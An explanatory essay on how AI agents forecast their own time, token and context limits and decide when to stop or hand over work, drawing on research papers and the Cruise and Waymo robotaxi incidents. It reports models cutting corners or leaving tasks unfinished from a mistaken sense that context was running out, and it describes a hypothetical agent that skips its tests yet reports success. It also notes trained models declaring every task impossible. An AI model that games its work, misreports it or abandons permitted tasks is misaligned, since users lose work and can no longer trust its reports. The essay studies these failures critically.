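Good calibration on easy questions can be misleading, because a model that is nearly certain of everything will look well calibrated on any test it nearly always passes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave recent models a short quiz on reading charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident, at 97.8%, but got only 84.3% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3% and 97.1% right.

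Some tests let a model decline to answer, so they measure what it does when it is unsure. One measure is the guessing rate, which is the share of the questions a model does not answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a guessing rate of 60% gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 5% gives two wrong answers and declines 38.

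A low rate does not prove that a model can predict which questions it will get wrong, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model that often guesses may be bad at predicting when it will fail, or it may predict failure and answer anyway. The same two explanations are possible for the capuchins that seldom chose the "uncertain" option. To tell which explanation is right for a model, testers would also have to make it answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

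## Keeping track of time, memory and computing budget

An agent that can do a task may still fail because it runs out of time, memory or money first. A chess program that would find the right move in an hour may lose the game if it has only five minutes. These limits differ from a motor's heat limit because the agent uses up the resource by thinking, including thinking about how much it has left. It therefore has to judge how much thought a decision is worth.

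### When another second of thinking pays

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of this judgement around 1990. They called it metareasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own reasoning, and treated each computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. A computation helps only if it can lead the agent to a better choice, and it delays that choice:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the delay

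Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Route A is worth 10 points for certain. Route B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, and route C is equally likely to be worth 6 or 11. In one second, the robot can simulate one route and find out what it is worth, but it loses a point for each second of delay.

If the robot leaves at once, it takes A and gets 10 points. If it simulates B first, half the time it finds a route worth 14, and otherwise it takes A, for an average of 12. The 2-point gain is larger than the 1-point penalty for simulating, so the robot does better on average if it simulates first.

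The robot should then set off without running a second simulation, of route C. If B turned out to be worth 14, C can't beat it, so simulating C would only lose the robot a point. If B turned out to be worth 4, C would beat A by one point half of the time, so simulating C would gain an average of 0.5 points but use up 1. If a storm were approaching and the robot lost 3 points each second, even the first simulation would be a mistake.

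Calculating the value of a computation also takes time, so Russell and Wefald relied on quick estimates, such as valuing each step as if the agent would act right after it. This can miss steps that are useful only together. For example, suppose route B passes through two gates, each unlocked half of the time, and is worth 20 if both are unlocked and nothing otherwise. Finding the first gate unlocked raises B's average value only to 10, the same as A, so checking one gate seems worthless. But checking the first gate, and then the second if the first is unlocked, gains 2.5 points on average for an average delay of 1.5 seconds.

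### Answers that improve until something interrupts

An agent can apply this theory most easily if its computations produce usable answers along the way. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s for an algorithm that keeps its best answer so far and improves it for as long as it runs. Another program, the monitor, can interrupt the algorithm at any moment and use that answer.

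The monitor needs a performance profile, a record of how good the answers usually are after a given time. Say a program plans a van's delivery round, and each minute of planning delays the van by a minute:

| Minutes of planning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the planned round, in minutes | 300 | 290 | 286 | 285.5 |

The third minute of planning saves four minutes of driving, but the fourth saves only half a minute, so the monitor should stop the planner after three. The profile is an average, so the planner may do better or worse on a particular day. The monitor can allow for this by occasionally checking the actual plan, though each check also takes time.

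Some algorithms produce an answer only if their time limit is set in advance. An engineer can make such an algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, with limits of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on. If it is interrupted after the first run has finished, it can return the answer from the last completed run, which had more than a quarter of the total time so far.

An early answer also has to be safe to use. A van can follow a slightly long route, but an early motion plan for a robot arm is unusable if it would make the arm hit a person.

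Language models that reason at length before acting can have a monitor too. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes one for a small model that runs on local hardware and can pass difficult steps to a larger model. After every 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, a probe reads the small model's internal activity and scores whether it has settled on an action. To train the probe, the researchers cut recorded reasoning short at various points. A point counted as settled if stopping there, and at every later checkpoint, gave the same action as the full reasoning. Once the model has settled, further thinking has no value in Russell and Wefald's terms, because it won't change what the agent does.

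Stopping early cut reasoning by 43% to 65% on programming, question-answering and simulated household tasks, compared with systems that could defer but always reasoned in full. A settled answer may still be wrong, so the software next measures the model's uncertainty about the action and defers if that uncertainty is too high. Farzaneh and Simeone argue that stopping early also makes this second check more reliable, since a model that keeps reasoning after its answer has settled can grow more confident in a bad choice.

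The software uses test runs to choose both thresholds so that average performance stays above a minimum and calls to the larger model stay below a maximum. If no pair of thresholds meets both limits, it has the small model reason in full and never defer to the larger one. This default avoids calls to the larger model but is not conservative about safety, since the small model acts alone.

### Why an agent can't fully predict itself

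Better monitors can improve an agent's forecasts of its own behaviour, but they cannot make every forecast correct. Suppose an assistant predicts whether it will file a report by noon, then reads the prediction and does the opposite. Either prediction would be wrong, and more computing power would not help, because the behaviour depends on the prediction.

The same trick proves a famous result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt, which here means finish rather than run forever. The proof has three steps:

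1. Suppose that a procedure H could always decide this correctly.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H answers "finishes" and finishing if H answers "runs forever".
3. Give D its own text. Whichever answer H gives, D makes it false, so H cannot exist.

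Both limits are narrower than they may seem. The first applies only to an agent that can read a prediction and act against it. An agent that never sees the prediction, or has no reason to defy it, may be quite predictable. Some predictions come true because the agent believes them, as when an agent that expects a job to take an hour spreads the work over an hour.

The second limit applies only to a procedure meant to work for every program. For many programs it is easy to tell whether they will stop, such as one that repeats a step exactly 100 times. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle it could detect an endless loop by recognising a repeated state. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so this is rarely practical.

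With a deadline, an agent doesn't need to know whether a search would ever finish, because a timer can end it after, say, 60 seconds. The agent can always find out whether the search finishes within that time, though it may have to run the search to do so. To predict this beforehand, it has to estimate from similar jobs. If 95 out of 100 similar jobs finished within an hour, an agent with two hours can reasonably start.

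### Forecasting how many tokens a task will take

Language-model agents have to make such estimates about tokens, which largely determine what a task costs. After each step, an agent typically reads the whole record of its work again, so the total grows faster than the number of steps. If the record starts with L tokens and each step adds g more, then

tokens read over n steps = n × L + g × n(n − 1) / 2

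If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 per step and rereads all of it at each step, it reads 190,000 tokens over ten steps and 580,000 over 20. An agent that expects ten steps when the task takes 20 would therefore underestimate its reading by about two thirds.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their own use on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers let each agent inspect the program and run commands first, but told it not to attempt the fix. They then compared its estimates with four real runs of each task.

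Every model underestimated how many tokens it would use. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, so even those forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Most models were worse at predicting how many tokens they would read than how many they would write. For GPT-5.2, forecasting cost less than 6% as much as the task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much.

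Part of the error is unavoidable because costs vary between runs of the same task. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the costs differed by a factor of 30. But the models also spent more on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models failed to detect when a task was beyond their ability, and kept rereading files and retrying.

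An outside forecaster predicts an agent's token use only slightly better than the agent does before a run, but much better during it. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary statistical models on records of agents' past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its own total use before the run were off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the outside forecaster's by 144,000. During the run, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its remaining use were off by 126,000 on average, and the outside forecaster's by 80,000. The outside forecaster uses the same kind of evidence available to the agent, such as how fast the record is growing, but makes better use of it.

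Agents are also too sure of their token forecasts. At the start of a task, GPT-5.4 gave ranges that should have contained the true total 90% of the time, but they contained it 52.7% of the time. The outside forecaster's ranges contained it 82% of the time.

### Recognising that the budget won't be enough

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can revise these forecasts as they work. They recorded five models doing four kinds of task without a budget limit: box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, bug fixes, and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. They then showed each model its own record up to each turn and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget.

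In all 20 combinations of model and task, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Models that were better at a task were only slightly better at estimating the resources it would take. In the warehouse, the agents' storage forecasts were mostly more accurate than a simple extrapolation from past use, but for money the extrapolation was often as accurate as the agents.

On runs that would fail, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved much of the wasted computing:

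| Model | Ranges that contained the true remaining cost (bug fixes) | Tokens saved on failed runs (all tasks) | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

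The rule would have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that estimates its costs poorly can evidently still give a useful signal to stop. But the researchers applied the rule to recordings of finished runs, so the result does not show how an agent would behave if it knew that the word "impossible" would end its run. The rule also saved almost nothing on the searches, which were so short that they usually ended before any warning.

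After training on examples from the box puzzles, a small model's accuracy at the simpler judgement, telling feasible from impossible runs, rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Some of that gain may come from learning to expect failure, since even the much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of the puzzles. Further training raised the share of estimated ranges that contained the true resource use from 10.5% to 47%. Training with rewards instead of examples sometimes led the model to declare everything impossible, which saves tokens but makes the agent useless.

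### Estimating time without a clock

The text a model reads shows how many tokens it has used, but not how much time has passed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long each of 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, would take them, and then timed them. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four. Two small open models typically guessed too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

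The large models seem to have based their estimates on how long people take. They cannot work out their own speed from the prompt, because the same answer may take four seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Finishing the task didn't improve their estimates, either. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken about eight.

When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, the models almost always correctly identified the slower one. To find out why, he chose 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 got only two right, so it was probably judging time by how hard each task looked. That rule fails on pairs like these, but it may be adequate for rough scheduling.

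The errors were larger in six jobs that involved several steps and tools. Estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that jobs that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. An agent that misjudges time this badly can't be relied on to meet a deadline unaided, but software can easily add the elapsed time to the record after every step.

### Does showing the budget help?

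The same software can display how much of a budget remains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching and reading web pages. After each search or page visit, a tracker showed the agent how many of each it had used and how many were left.

Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of one set of questions correctly with a budget of ten searches and ten page visits. Raising the budget to 100 of each increased accuracy only to 12.6%, and the agent averaged just 14 searches. It often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. With the tracker and the smaller budget, it reached 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the untracked agent with the larger budget.

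Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, but only by 1 to 2.6 percentage points. The tracker also gave advice on how to search with a large or small budget, so the budget figures may not account for all of the gain. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) goes further by instructing the agent to state how many tokens it expects its next step to use, then plan again once it learns the actual number.

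Newer models can still manage a budget badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a limited number of tokens to build a cheap tool that could do a language model's job. When the researchers let runs continue past the limit, the tools that Claude Opus 5 built for one task classified data better, with their average AUROC rising from 0.713 to 0.929. Opus 5 could build a good tool but had not done so within the limit. Most of the other agents fell short for reasons that extra tokens did not fix.

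### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran short of room

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can hold at once, including its instructions, the record of its work and the answer it is writing. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are given a limit of 200,000 tokens at the start, then receive an update after each tool call showing how many they have used and how many remain.

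This is about as good a sensor as an agent could have, yet Sonnet 4.5 often responded badly to the limit. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the limit (Fortune, 2025). That might be sensible, but the model also cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it judged that space was running out, even when plenty was left. Engineers call this "context anxiety", although the name describes the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that it feels anything.

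The essayist fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, adds that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave precise but wrong figures. As a remedy, Cognition switched on a test version with a million-token window. It is unclear why the model got the number wrong, since Anthropic's software supplies it. Cognition's system may not have passed the count to the model, or the model may have relied on its own estimate instead.

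Anthropic had the same trouble with its own agents. One of its engineers describes Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up long programming jobs too early as it neared its perceived context limit. Summarising earlier work to free up space was not enough to prevent this, so the engineers had to clear the context window completely and start a new agent, which read notes on what had been done and what remained. This worked, but it made the system slower and more complicated, and the new agent depended on the notes being complete.

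Later models do this much less. The same engineer found that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped wrapping up early, and removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone in that model and the resets as "dead weight". However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that this 2026 model occasionally suggests starting a new session or trims its own work in very long sessions, most often when it can see a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* no longer lists the problem, though its suggested instructions still tell the model not to stop because a session is long. These are engineers' observations rather than controlled tests, so they don't show how often each model stops early.

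Anthropic now recommends hiding the countdown from Fable 5 where possible, even though a tracker helped search agents. Those agents had been stopping with most of their budget unspent, and the tracker encouraged them to continue, whereas the countdown encouraged the coding agents to stop. Knowing the remaining budget is useful only with a fair estimate of what the remaining work needs, and models are bad at estimating that. With 40,000 tokens left, an agent that needs 10,000 should carry on as normal, while one that needs 100,000 should save its progress and report that the job is unfinished.

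Cutting corners is worse than either, because the user may not find out. If a coding agent skips its final tests to save space and then reports success, it has created a new risk by being careful about one limit. If it says it has stopped early, someone can still finish the job.

When developers have to show the countdown, Anthropic suggests adding a message that the model has plenty of space and should not stop. But an agent that reads this with only 2,000 tokens left may start a step it has no room to finish or record, so the software should check the real count before sending the message.

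## Turning an estimate of a limit into a stop or a handover

An agent that predicts failure must still decide whether to continue, stop or hand over the task. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to succeed and on how bad the consequences of a failure, a stop or a handover would be.

### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose that success is worth B, failure costs C, and stopping or deferring, whichever is cheaper, costs m. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and not acting is worth −m. Acting is the better choice when

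pB − (1 − p)C > −m

which rearranges to

p > (C − m) / (B + C)

A coding agent that has finished a change to a program can either install it or pass it to an engineer. If installing a working change is worth 1, installing a faulty one −4 and passing it on −1, the agent should install the change only if the chance that it works exceeds (4 − 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.6.

GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished work an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of it worked. An agent with that estimate would expect to lose 0.35 by installing the change, so it would install it rather than accept a certain loss of 1. It would actually lose 2.25 on average, since 0.35 × 1 − 0.65 × 4 = −2.25. The agent would have applied the rule correctly to a wrong estimate, much like the models that accepted too many contracts in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

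A wrong estimate does harm only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the agent's true chance of success were 65%, the agent would still be overconfident, but installing the change would be the right decision. When they are on opposite sides, the average loss from the error is (B + C) times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Here that is 5 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 1.25, the difference between losing 2.25 and losing 1.

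The threshold depends heavily on the costs. With B fixed at 1, it changes as follows:

| Cost of failure (C) | Cost of stopping or deferring (m) | Lowest chance of success at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 or more | Always act |
| 99 | 1 | 98% |

The rule is hard to use when a failure would be very serious. An agent would need results from several hundred similar tasks to tell a 97% chance of success from a 99% chance, and even then it would have seen only a handful of failures. For such tasks, a designer may do better to require a handover every time.

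A handover can also fail. If the helper succeeds with probability q and charges a fee γ, deferring costs m = γ + (1 − q)C − qB, and the threshold simplifies to

p > q − γ / (B + C)

The agent should keep a task only if its own chance of success exceeds the helper's chance minus an allowance for the helper's fee. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule for a small language model that can pass a question to a larger one. If the engineer in the example succeeds 90% of the time and charges 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the engineer would succeed only 40% of the time, deferring would lose an average of 2 plus the fee, so an agent that can stop for a loss of 1 should stop instead.

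### Asking now or waiting for more evidence

An agent can usually ask for help at any point in a task, and its estimate tends to improve as it works. Shaikh simulates the trade-off between asking early and waiting for a better estimate. A small model writes a 40-token answer, and each token gives some evidence about whether the answer will be right. The small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model it can hand over to is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each further token.

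A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. After the first token, it sets the threshold at 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. Most questions start well below that, so the small model hands over 62% of them after a single token. The rule does not include the option of waiting for a few more tokens before deciding.

The best policy takes that option into account by working backwards from the last token. It hands over early only if the estimated chance of success is below about 2% to 8%, and applies the full 75% threshold at the end. With this policy, 96.0% of answers are correct and 40% of questions are handed over, compared with 93.4% correct and 68% handed over under the simple rule.

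Waiting has little downside in this simulation because a half-written answer harms nobody. An agent that is deleting files or driving a car may do damage while it gathers evidence, so it should ask sooner.

Shaikh also simulated an agent that is confidently wrong by making some of the failing answers produce the same signals as successful ones. When this applied to 30% of failing answers, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model had not improved. A low handover rate can therefore mean either that an agent is competent or that it can't detect its failures.

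### Language-model agents that hand over hard steps

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built a deferral system for agents that take many steps. A small model reasons about the situation and then names an action. The software calculates how uncertain the model was about the wording of that action:

uncertainty = −(1 / L) × Σ log(probability of each token)

where L is the number of tokens in the action. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The researchers measured uncertainty in the action because it separated good steps from bad ones better than uncertainty in the reasoning did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62. Another language model had judged which steps were good, so these figures depend on its judgement.

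Working alone, Qwen3-80B, the small model, completed 68.3% of 400 simulated household chores, and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3%. Together they completed 80.8%, with GPT-5.2 choosing about 15% of the actions. The test cost about $16 with both models, $9 with the small model alone, and $45 with GPT-5.2 alone.

Most of this improvement did not depend on estimating the small model's limits. When the software handed over steps at random, at about the same rate, the pair completed 77.0% of the chores. Random handovers therefore produced about 70% of the gain, and the remaining difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance. But Piatrashyn and colleagues report that handovers based on the estimate did better than random ones for every pair of models they tried, which makes a real effect more likely.

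The handovers also tended to come late because, as Piatrashyn and colleagues explain, the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further down a wrong path. In a household simulation, the large model can often still complete the task, but a handover after an irreversible mistake would be useless.

Their threshold came from a budget of about five calls to the large model per chore, with no guarantee about the success rate. Farzaneh and Simeone use test runs to choose thresholds for their monitor that are guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to meet its limits on success and handovers. As with the conformal thresholds that some robots use, this guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble those in the test runs.

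Shaikh also tested deferral on real models, using 257 short programming tasks. The software estimated the small model's chance of success after each token and handed the task over if the estimate fell below 50%. On average, the handover happened 29% of the way through the small model's answer.

| System and task | Small model alone | Large model alone | With handovers | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
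| Piatrashyn and colleagues, household chores | 68.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% | About 15% of steps |
| Piatrashyn and colleagues, grid puzzle | 85.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | About 14% of steps |
| Farzaneh and Simeone, arithmetic | 85.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 26% of problems |
| Farzaneh and Simeone, programming | 71.9% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 35% of problems |
| Shaikh, programming | 62.3% | 80.9% | 74.7% | 37% of tasks |

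In the programming test by Farzaneh and Simeone, the system did no better than the small model alone. It cut the small model's reasoning by nearly two thirds, which by itself lowered the success rate to 62.0%, and the handovers only made up for that loss. In their arithmetic test, shorter reasoning seemed to make the model more likely to hand problems over. The version that reasoned for an average of 18 tokens handed over 26% of problems, while one that reasoned for 173 tokens handed over only 8% and got fewer right.

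Shaikh's system produced about as many tokens in total as the small model working alone, because it abandoned failing answers early. A version that finished every answer before deciding needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach the same accuracy. But these totals count both models' tokens equally, although each token from the large model takes more compute. Early decisions also relied on weaker evidence. The estimate's AUROC was 0.51 at the start of an answer, which is no better than guessing, and rose to 0.76 by the end.

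Even perfect deferral would have left many failures. Of the 97 tasks that Shaikh's small model failed, the large model also failed 43. In Farzaneh and Simeone's arithmetic test, the large model alone solved 147 of 1,300 problems, but the small model alone solved another 73, so handing over those 73 would have turned right answers into wrong ones. A safe agent needs to be able to stop when neither model is likely to succeed, but none of these systems allows that.

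The systems also apply the same threshold to every step. By the rule above, an agent should need more confidence to throw something away than to open a drawer. With one threshold for both, it will either ask too often before opening drawers or too rarely before throwing things away.

### An accurate warning can make things worse

Interrupting the agent and letting it try again is cheaper than calling a large model. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy with a critic, a separate small model trained to predict from an agent's run whether the agent will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it choose again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times per task.

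On questions that require information from several documents, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and 38% with the critic undoing actions. The same critic lowered Qwen-3-8B's score by at least two percentage points and did not improve GLM-4.7's.

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues ran each task with and without the critic and compared the outcomes. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The overall change in the success rate is

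change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive only if p(r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

When an agent is usually right, a critic has more successes to disrupt than failures to recover. For MiniMax-M2.1, the disruption rate was about 7.3 times the recovery rate, so the critic could help only if the agent failed more than 88% of the questions (7.3 / 8.3). It failed only 36%, so the critic was bound to do harm.

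The researchers then tried simulated household chores, which Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed. In a pilot with 50 chores, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the threshold was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the chores, which is above the threshold, and the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points:

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047

The pilot's success rate did rise by 4.7 points, but this hardly tests the formula, which only adds up recoveries and disruptions from those same runs. The full test on 202 chores is better evidence. In it, the best version, which added a warning, raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but not its size. The pilot's disruption rate came from very few successful runs, so the 82% threshold is uncertain.

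Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on the document questions by only four to eight points. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well the critic predicts failure, since it pools steps from different tasks.

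Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps. The agent already had the right answer, but after the software undid its action, it dropped that answer and started an unnecessary search. The search led to more interruptions, until the agent reached the limit on them. Vasudev and colleagues suggest not interrupting the first two steps. If the budget allows, they prefer letting the agent finish two attempts and picking the better one, which would have gained 7 to 11 points if the better attempt were always picked.

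The paradox applies only partly to an agent that stops because of its self-model. The critic was outside the agent, and it prompted a retry or a warning instead of a halt. A halt can prevent the damage a failure would have done, though it can't turn the failure into a success. With the payoffs from the first example, each correct halt improves the outcome by 3 (a loss of 1 instead of 4), and each mistaken halt worsens it by 2 (a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1).

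Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each success and loses 4 for each failure and 1 for each halt. If it succeeds at 64 of 100 tasks and never halts, its total is −80. Adding a detector that halts 80% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed raises the total to about −6, but lowers the success rate from 64% to about 58%. Developers who counted only successes would reject this detector even though it prevents most of the damage, so they also need to measure the harm from failures.

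### Where a driverless car can stop

A coding agent can usually stop at any moment and leave a draft behind. The risk of stopping a driverless car changes from second to second, since a stop that is harmless in a car park could cause a crash in a tunnel.

Engineers handle part of this problem in advance by writing down a capability limit for the car, called its operational design domain. The domain might be mapped city streets, at speeds up to 40 mph, without snow or floods. The car still has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. This is easier at the edge of the mapped area, where software can compare the car's position with the map, than at a road closure, which it may have to recognise from a few cones and a parked truck.

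If the car can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's name for its fallback state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the name is an overstatement. The industry standard defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but does not require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible. A car can therefore hurt someone on the way to its fallback state even when it works as designed.

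### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull out of traffic, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software could either pull the car over or keep it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. It was right to stop driving, but the misclassification led to the wrong fallback state.

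Koopman argues that the software had enough information to be cautious. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and lost her around the time of the impact, and a side camera recorded her legs throughout. In his view, the car should not have moved without approval from the remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. He writes that "ensuring that the AV asks for help when it needs to" is one of the challenges of immature automation.

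The threshold rule supports him. Waiting for the remote staff would have briefly blocked a lane, while moving could kill anyone under the car. If that harm is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The car had hit an object that its software failed to identify, so the software had no basis for putting the chance below 0.1%.

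The car stopped dragging the woman because it was monitoring its own movement. Her body was holding the car back, which made one of its front wheels spin. The software detected the slip, switched to a degraded mode and stopped the car about five seconds after the wheel began to spin. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Detecting the slip limited the harm even though the software never identified its cause, the person underneath. Stopping at the first sign of slip would have limited the harm further.

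Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that a car would stay put in the same situation. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An agent can't learn to predict such rare events from its own experience, which favours a cautious default after any collision it can't explain.

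Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have led Cruise's designers to make the cars move out of the way quickly. This is conjecture, but any designer faces that pressure, because people notice every unnecessary stop, while a dangerous movement may take millions of miles to show up. His account draws on reports that Cruise commissioned, and he advises readers to assume that those reports show the company in the best possible light.

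### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of a street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

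An agent that asks for help gets a quick answer only while helpers are free. Suppose 20 remote workers support a fleet of driverless cars and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If the fleet sends 30 a minute, most cars get a quick reply. If a blackout raises that to 60, the backlog grows by about 20 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait about five minutes, probably at a junction.

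This problem is easy to miss in tests of a single agent. If cars become unsure for unrelated reasons, their requests are spread out, and a small team can handle them. A blackout makes hundreds of cars unsure at once. In the threshold rule, m rises for every car as more of them defer. A car that doesn't account for the queue will keep requesting help after responses have become slow.

A stopped car can also trap others. In a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers deal with each car separately.

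In response, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller power cuts.

Information about the power cut could improve a car's estimate, since a dark traffic light is less puzzling during a known blackout. Asking the remote workers less often would be riskier. Waymo doesn't say how often they told a car not to go. If they almost never did, most requests were probably unnecessary, but if they often did, fewer requests could mean more dangerous crossings.

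### Cars that carried on along the freeway

Eleven months later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

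California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the construction site on Highway 101. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

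The ban changed what the cars were permitted to do without changing their abilities. It covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so Waymo will need other ways to show that its cars can recognise a closure.

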